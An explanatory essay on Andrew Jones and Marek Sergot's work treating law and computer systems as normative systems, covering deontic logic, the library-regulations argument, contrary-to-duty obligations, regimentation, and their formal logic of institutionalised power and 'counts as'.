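# Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot on institutionalised power and normative systems

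## Law and computer systems as normative systems

A normative system is a set of interacting agents, human or artificial, who act under norms they can break. The citizens and courts of a country form one, and so do the borrowers and staff of a university library. In the 1990s the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot proposed that computer systems are also normative systems, and that lawyers and software designers therefore need some of the same logic. Part of their work concerns obligation and permission, and the gap between what ought to happen and what does. The rest concerns institutional power, which is the capacity an institution's rules give someone to create a new fact within that institution, as a registrar does by marrying a couple.

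### The authors and their papers

Jones worked at the University of Oslo, in the philosophy department and at the Norwegian research centre for computers and law. By the time he published *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems* with Artikis and Pitt, he had moved to the informatics department at King's College London. Sergot worked in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London. In an online profile, he listed legal reasoning, the logic of action and the formal theory of organisations among his interests.

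In 1992 Jones and Sergot published an article on the place of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in the representation of law. They set out their general thesis in a 1993 chapter, *On the Characterisation of Law and Computer Systems*. *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995) reworked the 1992 article and made the specification of computer systems a second main topic. In 1996 they turned to power in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*.

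### Obligation, action and power

Deontic logic adds two operators to ordinary logic. OA means "it ought to be that A", and PA means "it is permitted that A". Either can be defined in terms of the other. A is permitted when its negation is not obligatory, so PA is short for ¬O¬A.

In the usual version, standard deontic logic, every situation has a set of ideal alternatives, possible worlds in which everything is as it ought to be. OA is true when A holds in all of them. By assumption, at least one ideal alternative always exists, and since A and ¬A cannot both hold there, they cannot both be obligatory. Logicians write this axiom as OA → PA, or equivalently ¬(OA ∧ O¬A). There is deliberately no axiom OA → A, because what ought to be the case may not be the case.

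Jones and Sergot represent action with an operator E_x, where E_x A means "agent x brings it about that A". E_x A implies that A is true, so the operator covers only successful action. In *Normative Positions*, Sergot assumes almost nothing else about it, and leaves open how x acted and whether x meant to. If R means that a book is back in the library by the due date, then O E_b R expresses borrower b's duty to return it.

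That formula leaves much open about other people's duties and permissions. Another person, a, might also have a duty to return the book, might be free to return it or not, or might not be permitted to touch it. The "theory of normative positions", which Stig Kanger began and Lars Lindahl extended, is a method for listing all such combinations. Kanger found 26 possible relations between two agents with respect to one act, and Sergot's generalised method yields 255.

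The theory of normative positions grew out of an attempt to make the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's account of legal relations precise. In 1913 Hohfeld sorted these relations into two groups. Right, duty, privilege and no-right describe the legal relation between two people, while power, liability, immunity and disability concern changes to such relations. For example, a librarian with a duty to collect fines may or may not have the power to waive one. As Sergot acknowledges, the theory does not cover power. The 1996 paper addressed this gap, drawing on the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C". In an auction, for instance, raising a hand counts as making a bid.

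### The thesis of 1993

In a passage quoted by Logrippo (2007) in *Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot hold that if one describes them abstractly enough, legal systems, computer systems and various other organisations are all "instances of normative systems". They use the term to mean "interacting agents whose behaviour can usefully be regarded as governed by norms". The agents may be people, computer systems or groups of either, and a single normative system may include different kinds of agent.

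Jones and Sergot count *abstract models* of computer systems, rather than the physical machines, as normative systems when it is useful to describe them that way. They claim that some designers will get their specifications wrong unless they treat part of what they specify as norms. This does not require programs to feel bound by those norms.

Sergot's earlier work had succeeded without representing norms. In 1986 he and five colleagues published a program that represented the British Nationality Act as a set of logical definitions. The program works out whether a person is a British citizen from facts the user supplies about their birth and parentage. Bench-Capon and Coenen say the Imperial College work was mainly meant to demonstrate the power of logic programming, in which programs consist of logical rules. Around the same time, Sergot's group argued that expert systems for law could do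 without deontic logic altogether.

That is right for most questions about citizenship. A definition cannot be broken, so a child who does not meet the conditions for citizenship has not violated the Act and is just not a citizen. Other rules can be broken, and Jones and Sergot used a very mundane set of them to show this.

### The argument from the library regulations

Their example is the regulations of the Imperial College library, which Visser, van Kralingen and Bench-Capon (1997), in *A Method for the Development of Legal Knowledge Systems*, reproduce. There are four rules:

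1. Borrowers must complete a separate form for each volume.
2. They should return books by the date due.
3. They must not exceed their allowance, which is six books for undergraduates, ten for postgraduates and twenty for academic staff.
4. The library will issue no book to anyone who has a book overdue.

The argument starts with borrowers who sometimes keep books too long, so that their behaviour differs from what the norm requires. Some rules exist only for this situation. The ban on new loans, for example, applies only to people who have failed to return a book on time. Anyone who specifies how the library works therefore has to be able to describe a breach and attach consequences to it.

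Suppose a programmer ignores the difference and enters the rule on returns as the factual statement that every book comes back by the date due. Either the ban on new loans never applies to anyone, or a member of staff records an overdue book and the description contradicts itself. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. The operator O lets the programmer state that books ought to come back on time without stating that they do, because OA does not imply A.

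Database designers faced the same problem. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, compare two constraints on a personnel database, that an employee's age never decreases and that an employee's salary never decreases. An entry that shows someone getting younger is wrong, but an entry that shows a pay cut may be correct and the employer at fault. A system that rejects the pay cut entry loses information it was meant to keep.

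Jones and Sergot conclude that deontic logic "in some form or other" needs to be taken seriously when someone has to make explicit the difference between the ideal and the actual. They do not claim that all legal reasoning needs it, or that the standard system is the right one. Whether a rule calls for deontic logic does not depend on its wording. The ban on new loans uses the word "will", as a forecast would, but a careless librarian can still break it. In their 1992 article, they blamed much of the confusion about deontic logic in law on a preoccupation with the surface wording of statutes.

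The program that Visser and colleagues designed for these regulations supports Jones and Sergot's view. It is meant to take a description of a case and list which norms were breached and by whom. To do that, it has to keep the norms separate from the facts, and each norm has a slot for "ought", "ought not", "may" or "can".

Logrippo accepts most of the 1993 thesis but not this part. The Code of Hammurabi, about 3,700 years old, contains some 300 articles, nearly all of which consist of an event, a condition and an action. Under one article, if anyone steals cattle, and the cattle belong to a god or to the court, the thief shall pay thirtyfold. A firewall rule that drops every packet from a certain address has the same form. Logrippo thinks that neither needs the concept of obligation, and that perhaps every normative system could take this form, though the list of rules might be infinite.

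But the two examples differ on the point at issue, because the firewall does drop the packet, while the thief may well not pay. The same article provides for a thief who has nothing to pay with, and condemns him to death. "Shall pay" is therefore a norm with a fallback, not a prediction. A program could record the non-payment in an ordinary data field and attach rules to that field, without using a deontic operator. This is a fair objection to any particular logic, but hardly to Jones and Sergot, since the field would then do the job for which they want the operator.

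### A late book and a fine

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises when someone has broken another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties cause serious problems for deontic logic. The library rules above do not mention fines, so the following example is not Jones and Sergot's own. Meyer and colleagues give a similar one with a fine of two dollars.

Let r stand for "the borrower returns the book by the date due" and f for "the borrower pays a fine". The natural translation of the case is:

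- O r: the borrower ought to return the book.
- O(r → ¬f): it ought to be that if the borrower returns it, the borrower pays no fine.
- ¬r → O f: if the borrower does not return it, the borrower ought to pay a fine.
- ¬r: the borrower does not return it.

These four statements are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, although any library user would find them consistent. The logic contains the axiom O(A → B) → (OA → OB). With r for A and ¬f for B, O(r → ¬f) and O r give O¬f, which means that the borrower ought not to pay. But ¬r and ¬r → O f give O f by modus ponens, which means that the borrower ought to pay. The axiom ¬(OA ∧ O¬A) rules out having both. Since anything follows from an inconsistent set of statements, one can derive from these four that the borrower ought to burn the book.

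The two conditionals are translated differently, but giving them the same form does not help, as Meyer and colleagues show with a version of Chisholm's puzzle in which someone ought to go to a party. If the rule about fines becomes O(¬r → f), it already follows from O r, whatever f is, so it adds nothing. Worse, we can no longer derive O f, only O¬f, which means that the late borrower ought not to pay the fine.

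If the rule for punctual borrowers is instead r → O¬f, the contradiction goes away and O f stays. But r → O¬f now follows from the mere fact that the book is late, and so does r → O f. O r and O f also together imply O(r ∧ f), so in every ideal alternative the borrower returns the book on time and pays a fine. And if f means "pays the fine *for returning this book late*", then f implies ¬r, so O f implies O¬r, which contradicts O r.

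Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, trace the failure to the logic's division of worlds into ideal ones and the rest, which cannot express that some imperfect worlds are better than others. Jones and Ingmar Pörn had made a similar diagnosis in 1985. They distinguished ideal from sub-ideal versions of a situation, and held that A ought to be the case when it holds in all the ideal versions and fails in at least one sub-ideal version. This lets the logic represent breaches and stops logical truths from counting as duties. The problem of the punctual borrower who pays a fine remains, because if the borrower ought to return the book and also ought to pay, both still happen together in all the ideal versions.

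To remedy this, Prakken and Sergot tie each obligation to a context, meaning what people treat as settled when they decide what to do. They write O_B A for "given B, it ought to be that A". The library case becomes O r, O¬f and O_¬r f. These are consistent because one ranking of the possible outcomes makes all three true. In the best outcome, the borrower returns the book on time and pays no fine, so O r and O¬f are true. In the best outcome where the book is late, the borrower pays the fine, so O_¬r f is true.

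They also insist that the duty to pay the fine does not cancel the duty to return the book. Some researchers had proposed treating contrary-to-duty rules like exceptions, with the later duty overriding the earlier one. A 1997 review of Prakken and Sergot's 1996 article *Contrary-to-duty obligations* illustrates the problem with a faculty meeting that members must attend. A rule excusing anyone who is seriously ill is an exception, because it removes the duty to attend. A rule that absentees must inform the dean leaves that duty in place, so a member who is absent without being ill has still breached it, even after informing the dean. Similarly, if the fine cancelled the duty to return the book, it would be a hire charge rather than a penalty.

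Prakken and Sergot acknowledge that their work was incomplete. Their first system allowed conclusions they did not want, and they could not see how to repair it directly. It is hard to decide which other duties survive a breach. For instance, a borrower with a late book must still keep within the allowance, but a ranking of outcomes alone does not guarantee that the borrower does so in the best outcomes where the book is late. Prakken and Sergot conclude that the existing logics based on such rankings, which go back to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, need extending even for basic cases, and that the standard technical devices seem unable to do it.

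This is somewhat awkward for the argument from the library, which brings in deontic logic to handle breaches with consequences, because the best-known deontic logic breaks down in those cases. The argument therefore relies heavily on the phrase "in some form or other", which leaves room for a different deontic logic.

### Designing out violations

A programmer might answer that the problem need never arise. Laws have to provide for disobedience because people can disobey, but a computer can be programmed to block forbidden actions. Logrippo takes roughly this view, holding that in computing, calling a behaviour forbidden just means that it will not happen.

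*Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt) reports that Jones and Sergot's 1993 chapter calls the strategy of forcing compliance and eliminating forbidden behaviour "regimentation". *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits the same chapter with being the first in this technical field to distinguish regimentation from regulation, where agents can still break a norm and the system has to influence what they choose.

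Regimentation works when the system controls every way of reaching the forbidden result. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose software can keep an account from going below zero because the account exists only inside the software. The software cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

The library's rules divide in the same way. A computer at the issue desk can refuse a loan to anyone who has not completed the form or who has a book overdue. It cannot make a student return a book, which *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, uses as its example of a norm that nobody can regiment. The computer can only partly enforce the borrowing allowance. It can refuse an undergraduate a seventh book, but a lecturer with fifteen books who loses the job and stays on as a postgraduate goes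 five over the limit without borrowing another book.

Artikis and colleagues think that systems need sanctions because the opportunities for effective regimentation are usually very limited. This judgement is later than the 1993 chapter, but Sergot shares it. Grossi and colleagues add that regimentation has drawbacks even where it is possible. It makes a system more predictable, but people commonly expect it to make the system less flexible and less efficient. Whoever writes the rules can also make mistakes, and a mistake is worse in a rule that nobody can break.

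The objection also faces a problem when applied to the computer system itself. Meyer and colleagues give this specification: there should be no error; if there is an error, there should be a warning; if there is no error, there should be no warning; there is an error. This has the same structure as the late library book example but involves no borrower. Components fail, so a designer who wants a system to cope with failure has to specify what it should do when it is not working as it should.

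Deciding what to block also requires a view about what is forbidden. Jones and Sergot (1992) applied their logic at this stage in *Formal Specification of Security Requirements using the Theory of Normative Positions*, to clarify requirements about who may access what. Logrippo's own example is a hospital policy that the accounting department shall not see patients' health histories. Logrippo writes that when accountants try, the system will block the request, or they will be penalised. Only blocking the request fits the claim that forbidden things do not happen.

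A system's designers can also block an action in more than one way. Artikis and colleagues describe an automated auction whose designers want to prevent certain bids. The designers can disable the transmission, so the bid never arrives, or change the definition of a valid bid, so the message arrives but has no effect on the price. In the second case the bidder can still send the message but no longer has the power to make it count as a valid bid.

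## Power, permission and practical ability

Jones and Sergot's 1996 paper uses the example of a head of department who signs a purchase agreement and so obliges the employer to pay. The signature creates a debt because rules give that effect to the signature of whoever holds the post. If a student signed the same form, the physical act would be the same, but the employer would owe nothing.

An agent has institutionalised power when an institution's rules enable the agent to create an institutional state of affairs by performing a specified act. An institutional state of affairs, such as a debt or a marriage, exists only because of such rules. The rules must therefore specify who has the power, which act exercises it and what it can produce. For example, a head of department might be able to commit the employer to buying a microscope but not a building, and only by signing. According to Villa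 Rosas's *Commanding and Defining* (2017), the legal philosopher Alf Ross similarly divided the conditions for using a legal power into conditions on the person, the procedure and the scope of the result.

### Three senses of "can"

"The head of department can sign the agreement" might mean that the head is empowered to sign, so the signature would bind the employer. It might mean that the head is permitted to sign, because no rule forbids it. Or it might just mean that the head is practically able to sign, because the head has the document and a pen.

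The logician David Makinson separated these senses in *On the formal representation of rights relations* (1986). Sergot borrows Makinson's example of someone who has the power to marry couples but may have neither permission nor a practical chance to use it. The table adds detail to this example and includes two contrasting cases. "Permitted" and "able" refer to performing the ceremony, and "empowered" refers to whether the ceremony would create a marriage.

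| Case | Empowered | Permitted | Able | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A registrar holds a wedding against orders | Yes | No | Yes | The couple is married, and the registrar has broken a rule |
| Snow keeps a registrar at home | Yes | Yes | No | There is no wedding, but the registrar keeps the power |
| An actor performs a wedding on stage | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody is married, and nobody has broken a rule |
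| An impostor performs a wedding | No | No | Yes | Nobody is married, and the impostor has broken the law |

Power, permission and practical ability each occur in the table without each of the others, so none of them implies another. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), on a language for writing norms as software, also warns that someone who lacks permission to do something may still have the power to do it.

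A person can also lose power and ability at different times. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) describe a case loosely based on a real dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. An owner leaves goods with a broker and gives the broker the power to sell them. Once the broker has sold the goods, the power to sell remains, but there is nothing left to sell. If the broker instead goes bankrupt before the sale, the power lapses, but the broker still has the goods and, if the owner has already told the broker to sell, can still hand them to a customer. If a creditor then seizes the goods, the broker has a duty to sell goods that the broker no longer has.

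Marino and colleagues want designers to find such mismatches before a system goes into use. Their model classifies the bankrupt broker's sale as made without power, but it does not determine whether the customer becomes the owner, which matters most to the customer.

### Violation and nullity

Makinson writes, in a passage that Villa Rosas quotes, that someone who acts without permission still performs the act, though they may be punished. Someone who tries to issue a passport without the power to do so, however, has not issued one and has "only gone through the motions". The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, whom Davide Grossi and Jones quote in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), drew the same contrast. When people fail to comply with a constitutive rule, a rule that defines what counts as what, the result is "nullity" rather than "a sanction or a punishment".

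The two failures call for different remedies. The couple married by the disobedient registrar need a divorce if they want to be single, while the impostor's couple still need a wedding if they want to be married. An act can also be null when nobody has done anything wrong, as when someone makes a will with one witness too few.

Courts do not always treat a defective act as if it had never happened. A contract obtained by fraud usually stands until the victim chooses to set it aside. The victim is then challenging the contract's validity, which is a separate matter from whether the fraudster should be punished.

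### The attempt to reduce power to permission

Many theorists have tried to do without a separate notion of power. Villa Rosas lists Bentham, Austin, Kelsen and Ross among those who explain it through duties or permissions. This approach is attractive because deontic logic would need no additions to express power. For example, if M stands for "the couple is married", then x's power to marry them would be P E_x M, which means that x is permitted to bring it about that they are married.

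The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright worked out a version of this in *Norms of Higher Order*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). Some norms concern ordinary acts, such as parking a car, and others concern issuing norms. Von Wright calls a permission to issue norms a "competence norm". City magistrates, for instance, have the power to set speed limits because a higher authority permits them to. A norm is valid, in his sense, if a higher norm permitted issuing it, and invalid if a higher norm forbade issuing it.

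In deontic logic, forbidden things can still happen. The formula ¬P E_x M is consistent with E_x M, just as a duty to return a library book is consistent with keeping it. So if lacking a power were only lacking a permission, the impostor could marry couples, though illegally. Von Wright's definition of invalidity has the same defect. It describes a norm that exists but was wrongly issued by an authority, whereas someone without the power to issue a norm fails to issue one.

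Bulygin objected that the reduction also turns a ban on using a power into a contradiction. Suppose a university freezes spending and tells its heads of department to sign nothing. It might mean to withdraw their power, so that their signatures no longer bind the university, or it might leave the power in place and discipline anyone who uses it. If the power is just a permission, the university cannot do the second without both permitting and forbidding the same act. But lawyers see no contradiction here, and Villa Rosas points out that a rule against exercising a power presupposes that someone has it.

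Von Wright accepts that one authority cannot both permit and forbid the same act to the same agent on the same occasion. But one authority can permit an act that another forbids, and the resulting norm is then both valid and invalid. This avoids the contradiction, but if purchase agreements worked the same way, the seller could not tell from this whether the university owed any money.

Makinson also noticed that people can have permission *not* to do something, while it is very strange to speak of a power not to do it. A registrar needs no institutional rule to refrain from marrying people. Von Wright required that someone with delegated power be free to use it or not. But a registrar with a duty to marry every eligible couple lacks that freedom and still has the power to marry them.

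Bulygin had once held a reductive view too. In 1971, he and Carlos Alchourrón described competence norms as permissions of a special kind that also make someone a judge. The norms' role in making someone a judge is enough to explain nullity, since the rulings of someone who is not a judge are not judgments. The two later dropped the idea of permission and treated competence norms purely as definitions.

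### What the theory of normative positions leaves out

Kanger and Lindahl's theory of normative positions does not represent power either, because it builds all its formulas from obligation, permission and the action operator E_x. Agent a either brings about the marriage M, brings about its opposite, or does neither. Each of these is either permitted or not, and at least one must be permitted, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 positions for a single agent.

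None of the seven positions specifies whether the couple would be married if a said the words. The logic allows a passer-by to occupy any of them. Sergot's finer list of 255 positions for two agents uses the same operators, so it does not specify this either. Even E_a M, which means that a brought about the marriage, does not imply that a has the power, since a might have persuaded a registrar to perform the ceremony. Pörn's related work adds an operator for "can", but it stands for practical possibility.

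Sergot reports that Lindahl came to see Kanger's types of right as a typology of duties. Lindahl had discussed power in the second half of a 1977 book, but Villa Rosas classes that treatment as reductive. Lindahl's later paper *Legal Power* distinguishes power from both permissibility and practical ability.

### Power as a case of "counts as"

Jones and Sergot's analysis centres on the link between an act and its result. They argue that when designated agents in an institution perform designated kinds of act in specific circumstances, those acts count as creating or changing institutional states of affairs. The registrar's words count as marrying the couple, and the head of department's signature counts as committing the employer to pay. To have an institutional power is to be an agent whose acts count in this way.

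This accounts for the cases in the table. The link concerns what an act would achieve, so it can hold even when a rule forbids the act or snow prevents it. Where there is no link, as with the actor and the impostor, the words have no institutional effect. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, likewise treat a raised hand at an auction as an attempt to bid, which succeeds only if the rules of the auction make it effective.

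"Counts as" also covers cases in which nobody exercises a power. In the same handbook, Grossi and Jones give the example of a chess position that counts as checkmate. The rules link an arrangement of pieces, described without mentioning an agent, to an institutional fact. A logic of "counts as" therefore applies to much more than power, and something more is needed to distinguish powers from the other cases.

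For many lawyers, this further element is intention. *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* quotes Visa Kurki's definition, under which someone exercises a legal competence only if they act in order to bring about the legal result, and the result follows partly because they had that purpose. A driver who carelessly hits a parked car creates a duty to pay for the damage, but few people would say that the driver exercised a power. Requiring a "designated agent" does not clearly exclude the driver, since a rule can designate anyone who drives, much as the rules on wills designate nearly every adult. Jones and Sergot's general description of power, at least as Sergot summarises it, does not mention intention.

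Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, argues that the 1996 paper captures Searle's notion of power rather than Hohfeld's. For Hohfeld, a power is always a relation between two parties, so it matters whose legal position the holder can change. An American state can summon its citizens for jury service, but it has no power to impose that duty on Markovich, who is Hungarian. The difference seems smaller than it sounds, because the result of an act can also be a relation between two parties. For example, the head of department's signature makes the employer owe money to a particular seller. Markovich also calls the two notions very close.

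### The power to sue

The theory of normative positions has a second gap. The formula for the borrower's duty, O E_b R, does not specify to whom b owes the return of the book. Makinson considered a definition that might fill this gap using power: x owes y a duty that F if and only if, if F is not the case, y has the power to start legal action against x over it. The philosopher Carl Wellman expressed a similar view in 1989.

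Sergot rejects this because people can sue without a good claim. Filing the right papers counts as starting a lawsuit, even if the court later throws the case out. If a stranger can sue the borrower over the late book, then by this definition the borrower owed the stranger its return. Sergot suggests that the definition should require a power to sue "with some expectation of success". Requiring guaranteed success would be too strong, since no lawsuit is certain to succeed, and Sergot does not see how to make the weaker condition precise.

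Makinson pointed out another problem, caused by the word "if". In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the borrower does return the book, "if the book is not returned, y can sue" is automatically true for every y, which would mean that the borrower owed its return to everybody.

Markovich solves this by replacing the power to sue with a claim against the court. On this account, x owes y a duty to bring about F just when, *necessarily*, if x fails to do so, y has a claim that the court make x compensate for the failure. Without "necessarily", the conditional would be true whenever x did what was required. The stranger can still file a lawsuit but has no claim to compensation. The definition also works for children, who have rights but lack the legal capacity to act on them, and for cases that a public authority brings on its own initiative.

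But if y has a claim against the court, the court owes y a duty, so Markovich is explaining one duty by another. To avoid an infinite regress, Markovich either exempts the court from the definition or ends the chain at the highest court of appeal. This is a smaller problem for Markovich than for someone who hoped to define duties by powers, because Markovich follows Hohfeld in thinking that these notions cannot be reduced to anything else.

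Sergot sees promise in Lindahl's suggestion to define a duty owed to someone without referring to power. On this definition, x owes y a duty that F when, necessarily, if F is not the case, x has wronged y. This avoids the problem of the stranger, because returning a library book late does not wrong a stranger. However, Lindahl takes "wronged" as a basic term, so the definition does not explain why returning the book late wrongs the library.

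## The logic of counts-as

Jones and Sergot write A ⇒_s B for "in institution s, A counts as B". They treat this conditional as basic and specify which counts-as statements follow from which others. They connect it to a second operator, D_s, which expresses what the institution recognises. In their survey of later work, Grossi and Jones report that researchers have hardly criticised the principles for the conditional, except for transitivity.

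The conditional expresses power when it links two actions. In *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, Governatori and Rotolo explain that E_x A ⇒_s E_x B represents x's power to produce B by bringing about A. For example, a head of department buys a microscope by signing a form. E_x A ⇒_s E_y B means that x's act counts as an act of y's, as when an agent signs a contract in a client's name.

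### The principles

The conditional obeys five principles:

1. If B and C are logically equivalent, A ⇒_s B is true exactly when A ⇒_s C is. The wording of the result makes no difference.
2. If A and C are logically equivalent, A ⇒_s B is true exactly when C ⇒_s B is. "Sign and date the form" and "date and sign the form" state the same condition.
3. ((A ⇒_s B) ∧ (A ⇒_s C)) → (A ⇒_s (B ∧ C)). If signing counts as buying the microscope and also counts as accepting the seller's terms, it counts as doing both.
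4. ((A ⇒_s B) ∧ (C ⇒_s B)) → ((A ∨ C) ⇒_s B). If a raised hand counts as a bid and a nod counts as a bid, then "a raised hand or a nod" counts as a bid.
5. ((A ⇒_s B) ∧ (B ⇒_s C)) → (A ⇒_s C). If a nod counts as a bid and a bid counts as an offer to pay, a nod counts as an offer to pay. This is transitivity.

These principles suit the way people draft laws. Ross pointed out that a term like "owner" reduces the number of rules needed. Suppose there are three ways to acquire goods and four legal consequences of having them. Linking each way directly to each consequence takes twelve rules. Using "owner" as an intermediate term takes seven, three about who is an owner and four about what follows from being one. In the logic, principle 4 combines the three rules into one, and principle 3 does the same for the four. Transitivity then links the ways of acquiring goods directly to the consequences.

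D_s A means "it is a constraint of institution s that A", or more loosely "s recognises that A". Logicians call an operator of this type KD, after its two axioms:

- K: D_s(A → B) → (D_s A → D_s B). The institution recognises what follows from the things it recognises.
- D: ¬D_s ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. The institution never recognises a contradiction.

The logic also has a rule that if A is a theorem, so is D_s A. The obligation operator O obeys the same principles in standard deontic logic, and D_s A, like OA, does not imply A. One country can therefore recognise a marriage that another does not, which we can write as D_s m ∧ D_t ¬m without contradiction.

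Two further axioms connect the conditional to D_s. I will call them the rule bridge and the fact bridge:

- Rule bridge: (A ⇒_s B) → D_s(A → B). If A counts as B in s, then "if A then B" is a constraint of s.
- Fact bridge: (A ⇒_s B) → (A → D_s A). If A counts as something in s, then s recognises A whenever A is true.

If A counts as B in an institution, then the institution has the constraint "if A then B", but the converse does not hold. For example, every institution has the constraint "if A then A", because that is a theorem, but this does not make A count as A.

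Now let p stand for "the officer pronounces the couple married" and m for "the couple are married". The logic shows that the declaration works:

1. p ⇒_s m, which is the institution's rule.
2. p, which is a fact.
3. p → D_s p, from 1 by the fact bridge.
4. D_s p, from 2 and 3 by modus ponens.
5. D_s(p → m), from 1 by the rule bridge.
6. D_s p → D_s m, from 5 by K.
7. D_s m, from 4 and 6 by modus ponens.

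Step 4 does not require anyone in the institution to know about the declaration. The derivation is still valid if the officer forgets to record the wedding, so "recognises" here means that something holds under the institution's rules.

### Two inferences the logic blocks

An ordinary "if A then B" implies "if A then B or C" and "if A and C, then B". Jones and Sergot reject both inferences for "counts as".

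*Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, by Sileno, Boer and van Engers, quotes Jones and Sergot's example against weakening the result of a counts-as statement. When a registrar says "I pronounce you man and wife", the words count as a means of guaranteeing that two people are married. If the result could be weakened, the same words would count as a means of guaranteeing that either Nixon is impeached or the two are married. A registrar has no power over impeachment, and Jones and Sergot call the conclusion "bizarre".

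The example against adding a condition concerns someone who manipulates an official. Suppose x has the power to marry a couple by performing a ritual R, so E_x R ⇒_s m, and y gets x to perform it, so E_y E_x R. Since E covers only successful action, E_y E_x R implies E_x R and is therefore logically equivalent to E_x R ∧ E_y E_x R. If one could add a condition, E_x R ⇒_s m would give (E_x R ∧ E_y E_x R) ⇒_s m, which by principle 2 gives E_y E_x R ⇒_s m. The manipulator would then have the power to marry people. Jones and Sergot reply that "institutional power is not transferable in that way".

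The couple are still married, because x performed the ritual and D_s m follows from that. The logic gives no reason to think that y has the power, but it does not rule this out, and an institution could still confer the power on y by a separate rule.

Blocking these inferences means that the joining principles no longer work in reverse. If signing counts as buying the microscope and accepting the terms, it does not follow that signing counts as buying the microscope. Allowing that step would bring back the Nixon example, since B is equivalent to B ∧ (B ∨ C), from which one could split off B ∨ C. D_s largely makes up for this restriction. Once the head of department has signed, s recognises both results together and, by K and the rule for theorems, each one separately.

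Governatori and Rotolo object that D_s reintroduces irrelevant alternatives. If an institution recognises that someone made a bid, it also recognises that they made a bid or drank some water. This is true, but it seems fairly harmless. In D_s(m ∨ n), the disjunction is true because the couple are married, and the formula does not make the official's words a means of impeaching anyone. Governatori and Rotolo's own logic avoids the problem only because its conclusions are always single statements or their negations, so it cannot derive any "or" statement.

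### Exceptions

A more serious problem is that institutional rules have exceptions. Grossi and Jones adapt an example from Governatori and Rotolo in which the couple threaten to kill the officer unless the officer marries them. Let d stand for this threat. The rules seem to be p ⇒_s m, by which a declaration makes a marriage, and (p ∧ d) ⇒_s ¬m, by which a declaration under threat does not.

If p and d are both true, the derivation above gives D_s m from the ordinary rule, and the same steps give D_s ¬m from the exception. Together they imply D_s ⊥, which axiom D rules out. This contradiction arises even though the logic does not allow conditions to be added to a rule. The ordinary rule requires only p, so it applies whether or not d is true.

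There is a problem even if no one ever makes a threat. By the rule bridge, s has the constraints p → m and (p ∧ d) → ¬m, which together imply ¬(p ∧ d). So the institution has the constraint that officers never make declarations under threat. This is much like the programmer's mistake of entering "every book comes back on time" as a fact about the library.

Jones and Sergot could reply that the ordinary rule is badly stated and should be (p ∧ ¬d) ⇒_s m. The contradiction then disappears, and a threat leads only to D_s ¬m. But the rule now has to list every exception. Yamada (2019), in *Count-as Conditionals in Channel Theory*, illustrates the difficulty with a borrowed example about a torch. Turning on the switch lights the bulb unless the battery is dead, someone has taken the bulb out, and so on. The repaired rule also does not settle whether the couple is married when nobody knows whether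 there was a threat, whereas a registry would normally treat them as married until someone showed otherwise.

Governatori and Rotolo instead use defeasible logic, in which further information can defeat a conclusion. Some rules are strict, others hold only by default, and a ranking makes some rules stronger than others. B follows by default only if there is a rule for B whose conditions are met, the strict rules do not establish ¬B, and every rule for ¬B whose conditions are met is outranked by some rule for B whose conditions are also met. If the rule about threats outranks the ordinary rule, p and d together give ¬m, and p alone gives m. If neither outranks the other, p and d give no conclusion about the marriage.

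They also apply this to a company whose finance department can delegate invoices to the shipping department. When a clerk in shipping signs an ordinary invoice, this counts as finance having prepared it, and the goods can go out. For special orders, a higher-ranked rule blocks that result, so someone in finance has to sign. Computing everything that follows from such rules takes time proportional to the number of rules times the number of basic statements and actions times the number of agents.

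A programmer still has to supply the ranking, and so has to decide which exceptions matter. But the programmer can add a new exception without rewriting the old rule, as legislatures and courts usually do. I think this objection succeeds against the 1996 logic as a tool for applying rules as lawyers write them. The logic can still describe what follows once someone has stated the exceptions in full.

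### Classifying and constituting

Grossi, Meyer and Dignum argue that "counts as" has several meanings. Sileno and colleagues illustrate two of them with an example about vehicles. Suppose a by-law contains the rule that conveyances for people or goods count as vehicles. Bicycles are such conveyances whatever the by-law says, so they count as vehicles under it. The rule about conveyances is part of the by-law, while the statement that bicycles count as vehicles only reports how the by-law classifies them.

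To express this, Grossi, Meyer and Dignum use an operator [c], where [c]A means that A is true in every situation belonging to context c. They write [−c]A when A is true in every situation outside c. If Φ is the set of rules that defines the context, and ⋀Φ means that all of them hold, the two notions are:

- Classifying: A counts as B in c when [c](A → B).
- Constituting: A counts as B in c when A → B is one of the rules in Φ, and [c]⋀Φ ∧ [−c]¬⋀Φ.

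The second formula means that all the rules hold in every situation inside the context and at least one fails in every situation outside it, so the rules define the context exactly. Of the two intermediate notions, "proper" classification adds that A → B is false in at least one situation, and "ascriptive" counts-as adds that B is a newly introduced concept.

When "counts as" expresses classification, both of the inferences that Jones and Sergot reject are valid and cause no problems. Wherever the marriage rules apply, the couple are married in every situation in which y gets x to perform the ritual, but this does not give y the power to marry them. The Nixon and manipulated-official examples are therefore good arguments about power, but they do not show that every use of "counts as" must block these inferences.

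Jones and Sergot can reply that their logic already has something close to classification, D_s(A → B), which also allows both inferences. They acknowledged in 1996 that some states of affairs "count as, or are to be classified as" others. But their logic has no way to distinguish the rules that define an institution from the many constraints that merely follow from them.

The approaches also differ about institutional truth. Jones and Sergot infer D_s m from p ⇒_s m and p. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum infer the marriage m itself, but only with the further premise ⋀Φ, that the rules hold in the situation.

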